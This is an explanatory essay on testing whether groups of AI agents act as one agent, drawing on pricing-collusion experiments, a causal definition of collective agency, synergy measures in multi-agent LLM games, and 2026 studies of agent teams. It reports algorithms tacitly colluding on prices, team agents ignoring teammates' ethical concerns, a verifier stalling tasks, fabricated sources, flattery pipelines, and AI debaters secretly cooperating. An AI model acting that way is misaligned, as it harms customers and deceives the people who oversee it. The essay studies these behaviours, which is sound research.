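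Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [profit + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is how fast the program learns, δ is the weight it gives later profits (0.95 in the main experiments), and the last term is the highest estimate for the next situation, *s′*. The programs chose at random at first and experimented less over time. They could not communicate, and nobody programmed them to cooperate.

To compare the profits they ended up with, Calvano and colleagues used

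Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 if the firms compete fully and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist would. Across a wide range of settings for learning and experimentation, Δ averaged between 0.7 and 0.9.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round and let both continue with what they had learned. The other program responded by cutting its own price about 13 percent, for example from 1.78 to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profits, typically by 3 to 4 percent.

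Recovery alone would be weak evidence of a common goal, because a ball in a bowl also returns after a push. But when the forced cut was small, both programs charged even less than the forced price before they raised their prices again. A ball nudged up the side of a bowl doesn't roll farther up before it returns. Calvano and colleagues interpret the further price cuts as a sign of punishment.

They also removed the conditions that make punishment possible or worthwhile. Programs that could not remember past prices earned only slightly more than competitive profits. When δ fell to 0.35, so that programs gave little weight to profits in later rounds, Δ fell to 16 percent, and up to 12 points of that could come from the limited choice of prices. These controls are at least as informative as the forced price cut, because they link the high prices to the programs' memory of past prices and the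 weight they give to future profits.

The word "punishment" may still be too strong. In a detailed example, Calvano and colleagues traced what the programs would do from every possible pair of prices. From any pair except their usual one, both programs first moved toward low prices and then raised them. They did this even when a rival had raised its price, which is not cheating, so the drop might be a general response to unfamiliar prices. The drop still makes cheating unprofitable, which is what matters to customers, but it is weaker evidence that the programs respond specifically to cheating.

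The experiment also gives evidence on whether the two programs act as one agent. As with the two petrol stations, a single owner would favor the firm with lower costs. Calvano and colleagues lowered one firm's costs to a quarter of the other's. Both firms still earned more than under competition, but Δ fell from 85 to 71 percent. The ratio of actual to competitive profit was 1.44 times as high for the high-cost firm as for the low-cost firm. The programs' prices did not maximize their combined profit. This fits two programs that each pursue their own profit and have learned that price cuts are unprofitable better than it fits one agent setting both prices.

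### Slow learners and accidental high prices

The programs learned slowly, taking an average of 850,000 rounds to settle in the middle of the range of settings. That is more than 2,300 years at one price change a day, or about 19 months at one a minute. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices begin to rise much earlier, but they accept that the time needed is an open question. *Artificial Collusion* examines in detail how Q-learning works and finds that the programs learn to collude only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's objective. It also finds that the experiments commit competitors to the same algorithm. A real firm would probably replace a program that lost money for years, and its rival might use a different algorithm.

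High prices can also come from bad learning. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, in which programs that chose how much to produce kept output low and prices high. The effect was even larger when the programs had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, although such programs cannot punish a rival and would gain nothing by doing so. They had apparently failed to find the best strategy. Calvano and colleagues therefore checked whether each program could have earned more against its rival's final strategy. With enough experimentation, neither program could have done better in about half the runs, and the average loss from imperfect play was only 0.2 percent.

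Prices depend heavily on the choice of algorithm and market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning programs in every combination. The firms sold identical products, so the cheaper one won all the customers. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairs had settled near the competitive price. The clearest exception was a pair that both used UCB, a method that gives extra credit to prices it has tried less often. Their price stayed close to the maximum. But UCB learns only from its own profit and does not record what its rival charges, so the high price alone does not show that the two were punishing each other for price cuts.

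In the experiments of Calvano and colleagues, high prices were harder to sustain with more firms, but still possible. Δ fell from 85 percent with two firms to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

### Language models that set prices

Language models can learn to avoid price wars without hundreds of thousands of rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested whether such models would reach high prices without instructions to collude, and by what mechanism, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains. The models did reach high prices, and small wording changes in harmless-looking instructions had a large effect on how high those prices went, partly because of concern about price wars.

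Bichler and colleagues found that the result also depends on how a firm sets up the model. In one setup, similar to Fish and colleagues', the model received the full record of recent prices, including its rival's, and set one price each round. Two such models kept prices high even when their products were identical. In another setup, the model received a summary of its own profits and only occasionally chose new probabilities for charging different prices. With two of these models, prices moved toward the competitive level. An investigator who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss why the prices differed.

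For the second arrangement, the researchers built a simple program that imitates the model's choices. The program mostly keeps its previous probabilities, shifts them toward prices that have recently earned money, and seldom tries higher prices. This was enough to explain both why two such models set low prices against each other and why the model profitably undercuts slower learners. A short rule can therefore describe this part of the model's behavior without assuming a shared goal, even if the model reasons about its rival in words.

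When the researchers mixed different arrangements, prices sometimes kept changing in a pattern instead of settling. One model set a very high price, and the other learned how far to undercut it to win customers. From time to time, the first model briefly cut its price to win some customers back, then returned to the very high price. Both models could keep their prices above cost throughout.

This pattern would make the forced-cut test hard to interpret. Price cuts are part of the normal cycle, so a drop after a forced cut might have happened anyway. The investigator would have to run many copies of the market from the same point, force a cut in half of them, and compare the two halves. Language models keep notes on their earlier plans, so each copy would have to start with the same notes as well as the same prices.

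Differences between firms may also make high prices harder to sustain. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that if one agent is less patient than the other, it has more to gain from cutting its price now and is less deterred by the later consequences. Many experiments pair identical agents, so they may overstate how easily agents from different companies would coordinate.

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret but does not depend on a choice of simulation. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarizes several studies, including one of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. If the software only helped each station judge its own customers better, a single adopter's margins should have risen too. This suggests that the rise had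 something to do with how the two programs interact.

Differences in how quickly sellers can change their prices could also explain high prices. The same summary describes work by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, who found that prices rise for all sellers when some can change theirs faster than others. A slower seller that expects a quick rival to undercut it has less to gain from a low price, even if neither has learned to punish the other. Assad and colleagues also had no list of the stations that adopted the software, so they had to infer when each one did from changes in how it set prices. With copies of both programs, a regulator could force one to cut its price and watch how the other responds, then repeat the test with the programs' memory of past prices erased.

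## Testing groups of AI agents for a common goal

Calvano and colleagues' two pricing programs did not behave like a single owner, who would have sent more customers to the firm with lower costs. An observer can make the same comparison for any group by predicting how a single agent with a particular goal would respond to a change in circumstances, making that change, and checking whether the group responds the same way. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) bases a definition on this idea, using a detailed causal model of all the members and a simple one with a single rational agent in their place. The group is a *collective agent* if the simple model correctly predicts the results of interventions on the detailed one.

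The test, like Dennett's, is only whether describing the group as pursuing a common goal predicts its behavior. The members do not need to have a leader, share intentions, or know that they belong to a group.

### Matching a simple model to a detailed one

To compare the models, the observer needs rules for translating between them. Suppose Ann and Bob shop for one household. The detailed model has variables for what each of them buys, and the simple model has one for what the household buys. A rule called τ translates outcomes, here by adding up the two sets of purchases. A rule called ω translates interventions, so that a cut in Ann's income becomes a cut in the household's. The simple model is correct if

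P(τ(V) | y) = P(W | ω(y))

where *y* is an intervention, *V* stands for the variables in the detailed model and *W* for those in the simple one. In other words, the observer can intervene on the detailed model and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and apply it to the simple model, and the answer is the same. This must hold for every intervention that ω covers, and also when nobody intervenes.

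A constant utility function fits any behavior, so Jørgensen and colleagues look for *non-trivial* agents, whose policies change when something else in the model changes. Kenton and colleagues similarly require an agent to adapt when its actions have new effects.

### Two parts that do not seek reward

In actor-critic training, a *critic* predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an *actor* chooses actions. The critic's objective is to predict accurately, and the actor's is to choose actions for which the critic predicts a high reward, so neither has reward itself as its objective.

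Suppose the actor can go left or right. Going right leads to room 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise to room 0, while going left leads to room 1 with probability 0.2. The chance of a reward is 90 percent in room 1 and 10 percent in room 0. An accurate critic predicts

right: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

left: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

so the actor goes right. If an experimenter swaps the rewards between the rooms, the critic's predictions also swap, and the actor goes left. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this works for any probabilities. The pair always chooses as a single agent maximizing reward would, so it is a collective agent with reward as its goal.

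Kenton and colleagues had suggested describing the actor and critic as one agent but had not shown why this was justified. This description also accounts for an incentive that checking each part separately would miss. According to a standard analysis of the causal graph, neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence which room they end up in, but the pair clearly does.

The simple model has no variable for the critic, so it does not predict what happens if someone tampers with the critic. If an experimenter froze the critic's predictions and then swapped the rewards, the actor would keep going right and the pair would no longer maximize reward. The pair therefore counts as one agent only when the changes are limited to the rooms, the rewards and the action.

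A pipeline of language models could have the same structure. Suppose we instruct a writing agent to get high scores from a reviewing agent, and instruct the reviewer to predict how clients will rate each report. Neither agent has instructions to please clients. But if clients began to prefer flattering reports to accurate ones, a reviewer that learned from their ratings would score flattering reports higher, and the writer would flatter clients more. The pipeline would then behave like an agent whose goal is to please clients.

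### Why a shared goal is not enough

The actor and critic act as one agent even though they have different objectives. Jørgensen and colleagues also describe two agents that do not act as one agent, despite having the same objective. For example, two agents might each choose a meeting place. Each gets 2 points if both choose the café, 1 if both choose the station, and nothing if they choose different places.

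If both agents are choosing the station, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may keep choosing it forever. A single agent in control of both choices would always pick the café. The detailed model has two stable outcomes and the simple model has only one, so the simple model is wrong. The simple model would be right if each agent assumed that the other would adjust to its choice, because both would then pick the café. Whether a group is a collective agent can therefore depend on how its members reason about each other, even when their goals are identical.

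### When the members cannot adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a certain kind of group cannot be a non-trivial agent. Each member's policy must be *independent*, meaning that it stays the same whatever else changes, as a thermostat's does. The proof also requires that:

- every change possible in the simple model corresponds to a change that an experimenter could make in the detailed one
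- the translation keeps everything the members observe, so that situations that look different to them never count as the same situation for the group.

The result holds because the members' policies are fixed and the translation preserves their observations. An experimenter could produce any two sets of circumstances for the group in the detailed model. The members would respond to the same observations in the same way in both, so the group would too, and its policy would not change.

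The condition about observations excludes a kind of false alarm. Suppose a customer-service program passes urgent complaints to a manager and files the rest, but the observer's records don't distinguish urgent complaints from others. If the share of urgent complaints rises, the program will seem to have changed how it responds to complaints, even though its rule is the same.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using such results to check safety methods like debate, in which AI systems argue against each other. Debate could fail if the systems secretly cooperated. But a language model has an independent policy only if its weights are fixed and it keeps no memory of earlier tasks. The result also does not rule out optimizers in the broad sense, such as a group of fixed programs that play excellent chess together.

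### Countries as agents

To try out the definition, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from some pollution at home, but they lose from too much of it and from the world total. The researchers changed citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as an agent with the utility function

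U = A·q − B·q² − D·Q²

where *q* is the country's own pollution and *Q* is the world total. Setting the derivative to zero gives the country's best choice:

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q

They estimated *D/B* for each country and built a neural network to translate changes in citizens' preferences into new values of *A/B*. They used 1,000 sets of changes to train it and 500 others to test it, then compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the original pollution levels.

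The countries used three voting rules. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments encourage them to report honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. Under median voting, the country chooses the median vote. Under random dictatorship, a randomly chosen citizen decides.

| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Difference |
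|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The first result confirms what was already known. The citizens' utility functions add up to a function of the same form as the country's, so under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting each country matches the simple model's assumptions exactly.

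The median result is more informative, but it is weaker evidence of agency than it looks. For any set of pollution levels, some values of *A/B* make those levels the countries' best choices. A flexible enough network could therefore match any voting rule with predictable results, whether or not the countries had stable goals. The random dictator's results are unpredictable, which is enough to explain the failure there. Each country still perfectly pursues one person's preferences once the dictators are known. The baseline is also easy to beat, because it assumes that nothing changes. A harder test would compare the model with a network that predicts pollution directly, without assuming any goals. Another would estimate a country's utility function once, change only foreigners' preferences, and check whether it still predicts what the country does.

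Jørgensen and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept and say they chose simplicity over realism. They knew every citizen's utility function and could run as many interventions as they liked. With a real pipeline, an observer would have to guess which variables matter and pay for every run. The method also assumes that the members have settled into stable policies. Jørgensen and colleagues note that learning agents may cycle instead, as some of Bichler and colleagues' pricing models did.

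### Information that no member has alone

When nobody can intervene on a group, records of its members' actions may show how those actions are related. One way to study this is to measure how well the actions predict an outcome, separately and together.

The *exclusive-or* of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If the bits are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, either one alone gives no information about the result, but together they give one bit, which determines it. This is called *synergy*. If the two bits are instead always equal and the result copies them, either one alone determines the result, which is called *redundancy*. Information that only one source carries is *unique* to it.

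Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain how to divide up the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, have about a target Y:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the sources reduces uncertainty about the target. The information X₁ gives about the target is its unique part plus the redundant part, and likewise for X₂. That makes three equations with four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of the unknowns separately. They often set redundancy equal to the smaller of the two sources' information about the target.

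| Result | First bit alone | Second bit alone | Both bits | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of independent bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 synergistic |
| Copy of two identical bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 redundant |
| Copy of the first of two independent bits | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 unique |
| 1 only if two independent bits are both 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 redundant, 0.5 synergistic |

Researchers have proposed several other definitions of redundancy, and some of the properties they want it to have are incompatible. The number of terms also grows so fast with the number of sources that the full calculation is infeasible for six or more, so studies of larger groups usually look at pairs or triples.

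### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these ideas to groups of ten copies of the language model GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeded if the guesses added up to a hidden target. The agents could not see each other's guesses and did not know how many others there were. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

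Agents that all behave alike usually fail at this task. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 73. If they all guess 7, the total is 70, and if they all then guess 8, it is 80. To succeed, the agents have to differ, for example with seven guessing 7 and three guessing 8.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents got only the rules and advice to guess the middle of the remaining range. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. In the third, the agents had personas and instructions to think about what others might guess and to complement the group, so Riedl had partly asked for any division of labor that appeared.

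One of the measures compares the group with its members:

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(X now; V next)

*V* is the group's error, *X* is one agent's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and the sum runs over all ten agents. *S* is positive if the group's present error gives more information about its next error than the ten guesses do when counted one by one. The measure is conservative because it subtracts redundant information once for every agent that carries it. A second measure tests for synergy in how two agents' guesses predict their next guesses. A third measures how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error.

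Short records can show synergy by chance, so Riedl compared the results with data shuffled in two ways. He swapped guesses between agents within a round, which removes any lasting roles, and he rearranged short blocks of rounds, which disrupts how the group's behavior develops over time. He also compared the groups with simulated agents that followed the feedback mechanically and ignored each other.

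Taken together, the groups showed synergy on the first measure in all three conditions. But only about 3.5 percent of the groups passed the test individually, fewer than the 5 percent expected to pass by chance. The measure may therefore be useful for studying hundreds of similar groups but of little use for any one of them, which is a serious drawback for someone with a single pipeline to check. The pair measure did better, with 32 percent of groups passing.

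The pair results also depended on the analysis. In one check, Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two. When he compared these data with the mechanical agents, only the groups told to think about others showed synergy. When he instead removed steady trends from the same data, every group except those showed synergy. He attributes the second result to having too little data for three levels.

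The third measure separated the conditions more clearly. Three agents' guesses helped predict the group's next error only when the agents had instructions to think about others. Even then, the three guesses together predicted it no better than the best pair of them, which means much of this information was redundant. The agents in these groups also differed from each other more consistently; for example, some regularly guessed higher than others.

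The three conditions had similar success rates. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl argues that a group needs redundancy to stay aligned on the target and synergy to divide the work. Groups that fail play longer and have more time to develop synergy, so he measured synergy and redundancy over the first ten rounds only. About 23 percent of the groups had finished by then, and he adjusted for their absence.

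Among the other models tested, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in at most 14 percent of its games. Three more capable models succeeded in 51 to 75 percent and generally showed signs of synergy. One of these, Qwen3, often got stuck reasoning about what the other agents might be doing, until Riedl told it to repeat its last guess if it kept switching between guesses.

### What synergy says about goals

Riedl warns that synergy does not imply sophisticated thought, because it also arises among simple learning programs and in contagion. Synergy does not imply a goal either. The exclusive-or of two coin tosses is pure synergy, but the coins have no goal. A group can also pursue a goal without synergy. If ten identical robots push a car in the same direction, each robot's movements give the same information about where the car will go.

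Riedl and Rosas want researchers to call a system's behavior emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome relevant to the task. This would make many loose claims of emergence testable. A team of agents can outperform a single agent just by making more attempts, so better performance alone does not show emergence. But they acknowledge that the theory does not determine what counts as a part, which outcome to choose or how far ahead to look. These choices are part of the observer's reference frame.

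### Pipelines that drift from their instructions

Several experiments from 2026 report groups of AI agents that departed from what their designers wanted. The largest effects come from Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams. Ten of the tasks asked for business proposals in situations where American regulators had penalized real companies. The other two involved writing software, to recommend news articles and to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Teams using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics. The gap became smaller with a newer model, but not on every task:

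| Task | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 |

The gap is the team's score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's models showed little or no consistent gap.

In some teams, agents stopped emailing teammates who raised ethical concerns and finished the proposal without them. Shen and colleagues found in the transcripts that managers had divided the work into narrow tasks and left out the ethical constraints, and that agents working on those tasks ignored messages that did not help with them. This explanation is simpler than a group defending its goal, which is what the behavior looks like from outside. Every team also had the business goal in its instructions, so the teams lost a constraint rather than acquiring a goal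 that no member was given. Shen and colleagues scored the results and studied the transcripts, but did not test for collective agency or synergy.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, come closer to a group that moves against all its members' inclinations. They put 50 copies of a language model in a group and repeatedly asked one of them, chosen at random, which of two opinions it supported, after telling it what the others thought. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds. The probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed

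P = ½ · (tanh[β(m + h)] + 1)

where *m* runs from −1, if everyone supports the second opinion, to 1, if everyone supports the first. β is the strength of conformity, and *h* is the model's own bias. With β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 60 percent of the time. If 95 percent of the group supports the second opinion, it chooses the first only 4 percent of the time. A group that starts with such a majority can therefore stay there, although each agent leans the other way.

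Adding 35 agents that never changed their minds shifted the group's opinion on one question, and the opinion did not shift back after the researchers removed those agents. On a question about renewable energy, the group returned to its original opinion even after the researchers had added and removed 225 such agents.

The same equation describes a magnet, which can stay magnetized after the outside field is gone. De Marzo and colleagues used the equation to predict which groups would get stuck and how many stubborn agents it would take to tip them. Conformity and bias explain the behavior, so assuming a group goal adds nothing to the prediction, although an observer who saw only the first group might conclude that it had adopted a new goal and was protecting it. "Misaligned" here means only that a group disagrees with the opinion it would normally settle on. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable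 nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that such studies use different notions of alignment and that none shows that the members were perfectly aligned beforehand.

Other kinds of drift start from a goal that one agent already had. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes pipelines in which one agent's role takes over, such as a verifier that holds up the whole task in pursuit of certainty. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested single agents that had pursued profit for 15 steps and were then told to cut emissions. Some model families switched to the new goal at once, while others did so less reliably. Agents in a pipeline often receive each other's work as context, so an old goal might carry over from one to another in the same way.

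A group of AI agents may appear to pursue a goal that it does not have. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a pipeline of agents that was asked to write an impossible literature review. It first tried to invent the material, but over five attempts it moved toward refusing and proposing alternatives, which no agent had instructions or an individual incentive to do. The designers had deliberately given the agents that checked the work different information from the agents that wrote it. If checkers keep rejecting invented sources, a writer may run out of other options, and the pipeline would end up refusing without having honesty as a goal.

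In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, Auber (2026) had language-model agents each draw on one part of a shared canvas, without a set task or instructions about what the whole should look like. At first they produced elaborate but unrelated pictures. A hierarchy became clear in a later version, in which agents tried to predict the canvas, saw a ranking of the best predictors and preferred to imitate them. Those rules account for much of the hierarchy. Auber describes the experiments as preliminary.

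### Using records to plan an experiment

The two approaches have complementary weaknesses. Jørgensen and colleagues' definition requires an observer to propose a goal and be able to intervene. Riedl's pair measure needs only a record of what the agents did. His other measures also need a goal, because they use the group's distance from a target he had set. If nobody knows what a pipeline is pursuing, the observer has to try several outcomes, and some may show synergy by chance.

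Records also leave causes uncertain. If the writer and the reviewer in the earlier example read the same industry news, their behavior could change together without either affecting the other. Riedl therefore claims only that the present state of his groups helps predict their next state.

An investigator could still use records to decide what to test. For example, if the logs show that the reviewer's scores and the writer's drafts together predict client ratings much better than either does alone, the investigator would have reason to test whether the pair has the goal of pleasing clients. The investigator could then run a copy of the pipeline with simulated clients who prefer short reports, without changing either agent's instructions. A single agent that wanted to please clients would start writing short reports once it had seen enough ratings.

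If the pipeline does the same, the investigator could repeat the test with the reviewer's predictions frozen. If the reports then stay long, that would show that the pipeline had been adapting to clients' preferences through the reviewer. If they still get shorter, that would suggest the writer was learning what clients like in some other way, perhaps by reading the ratings directly.
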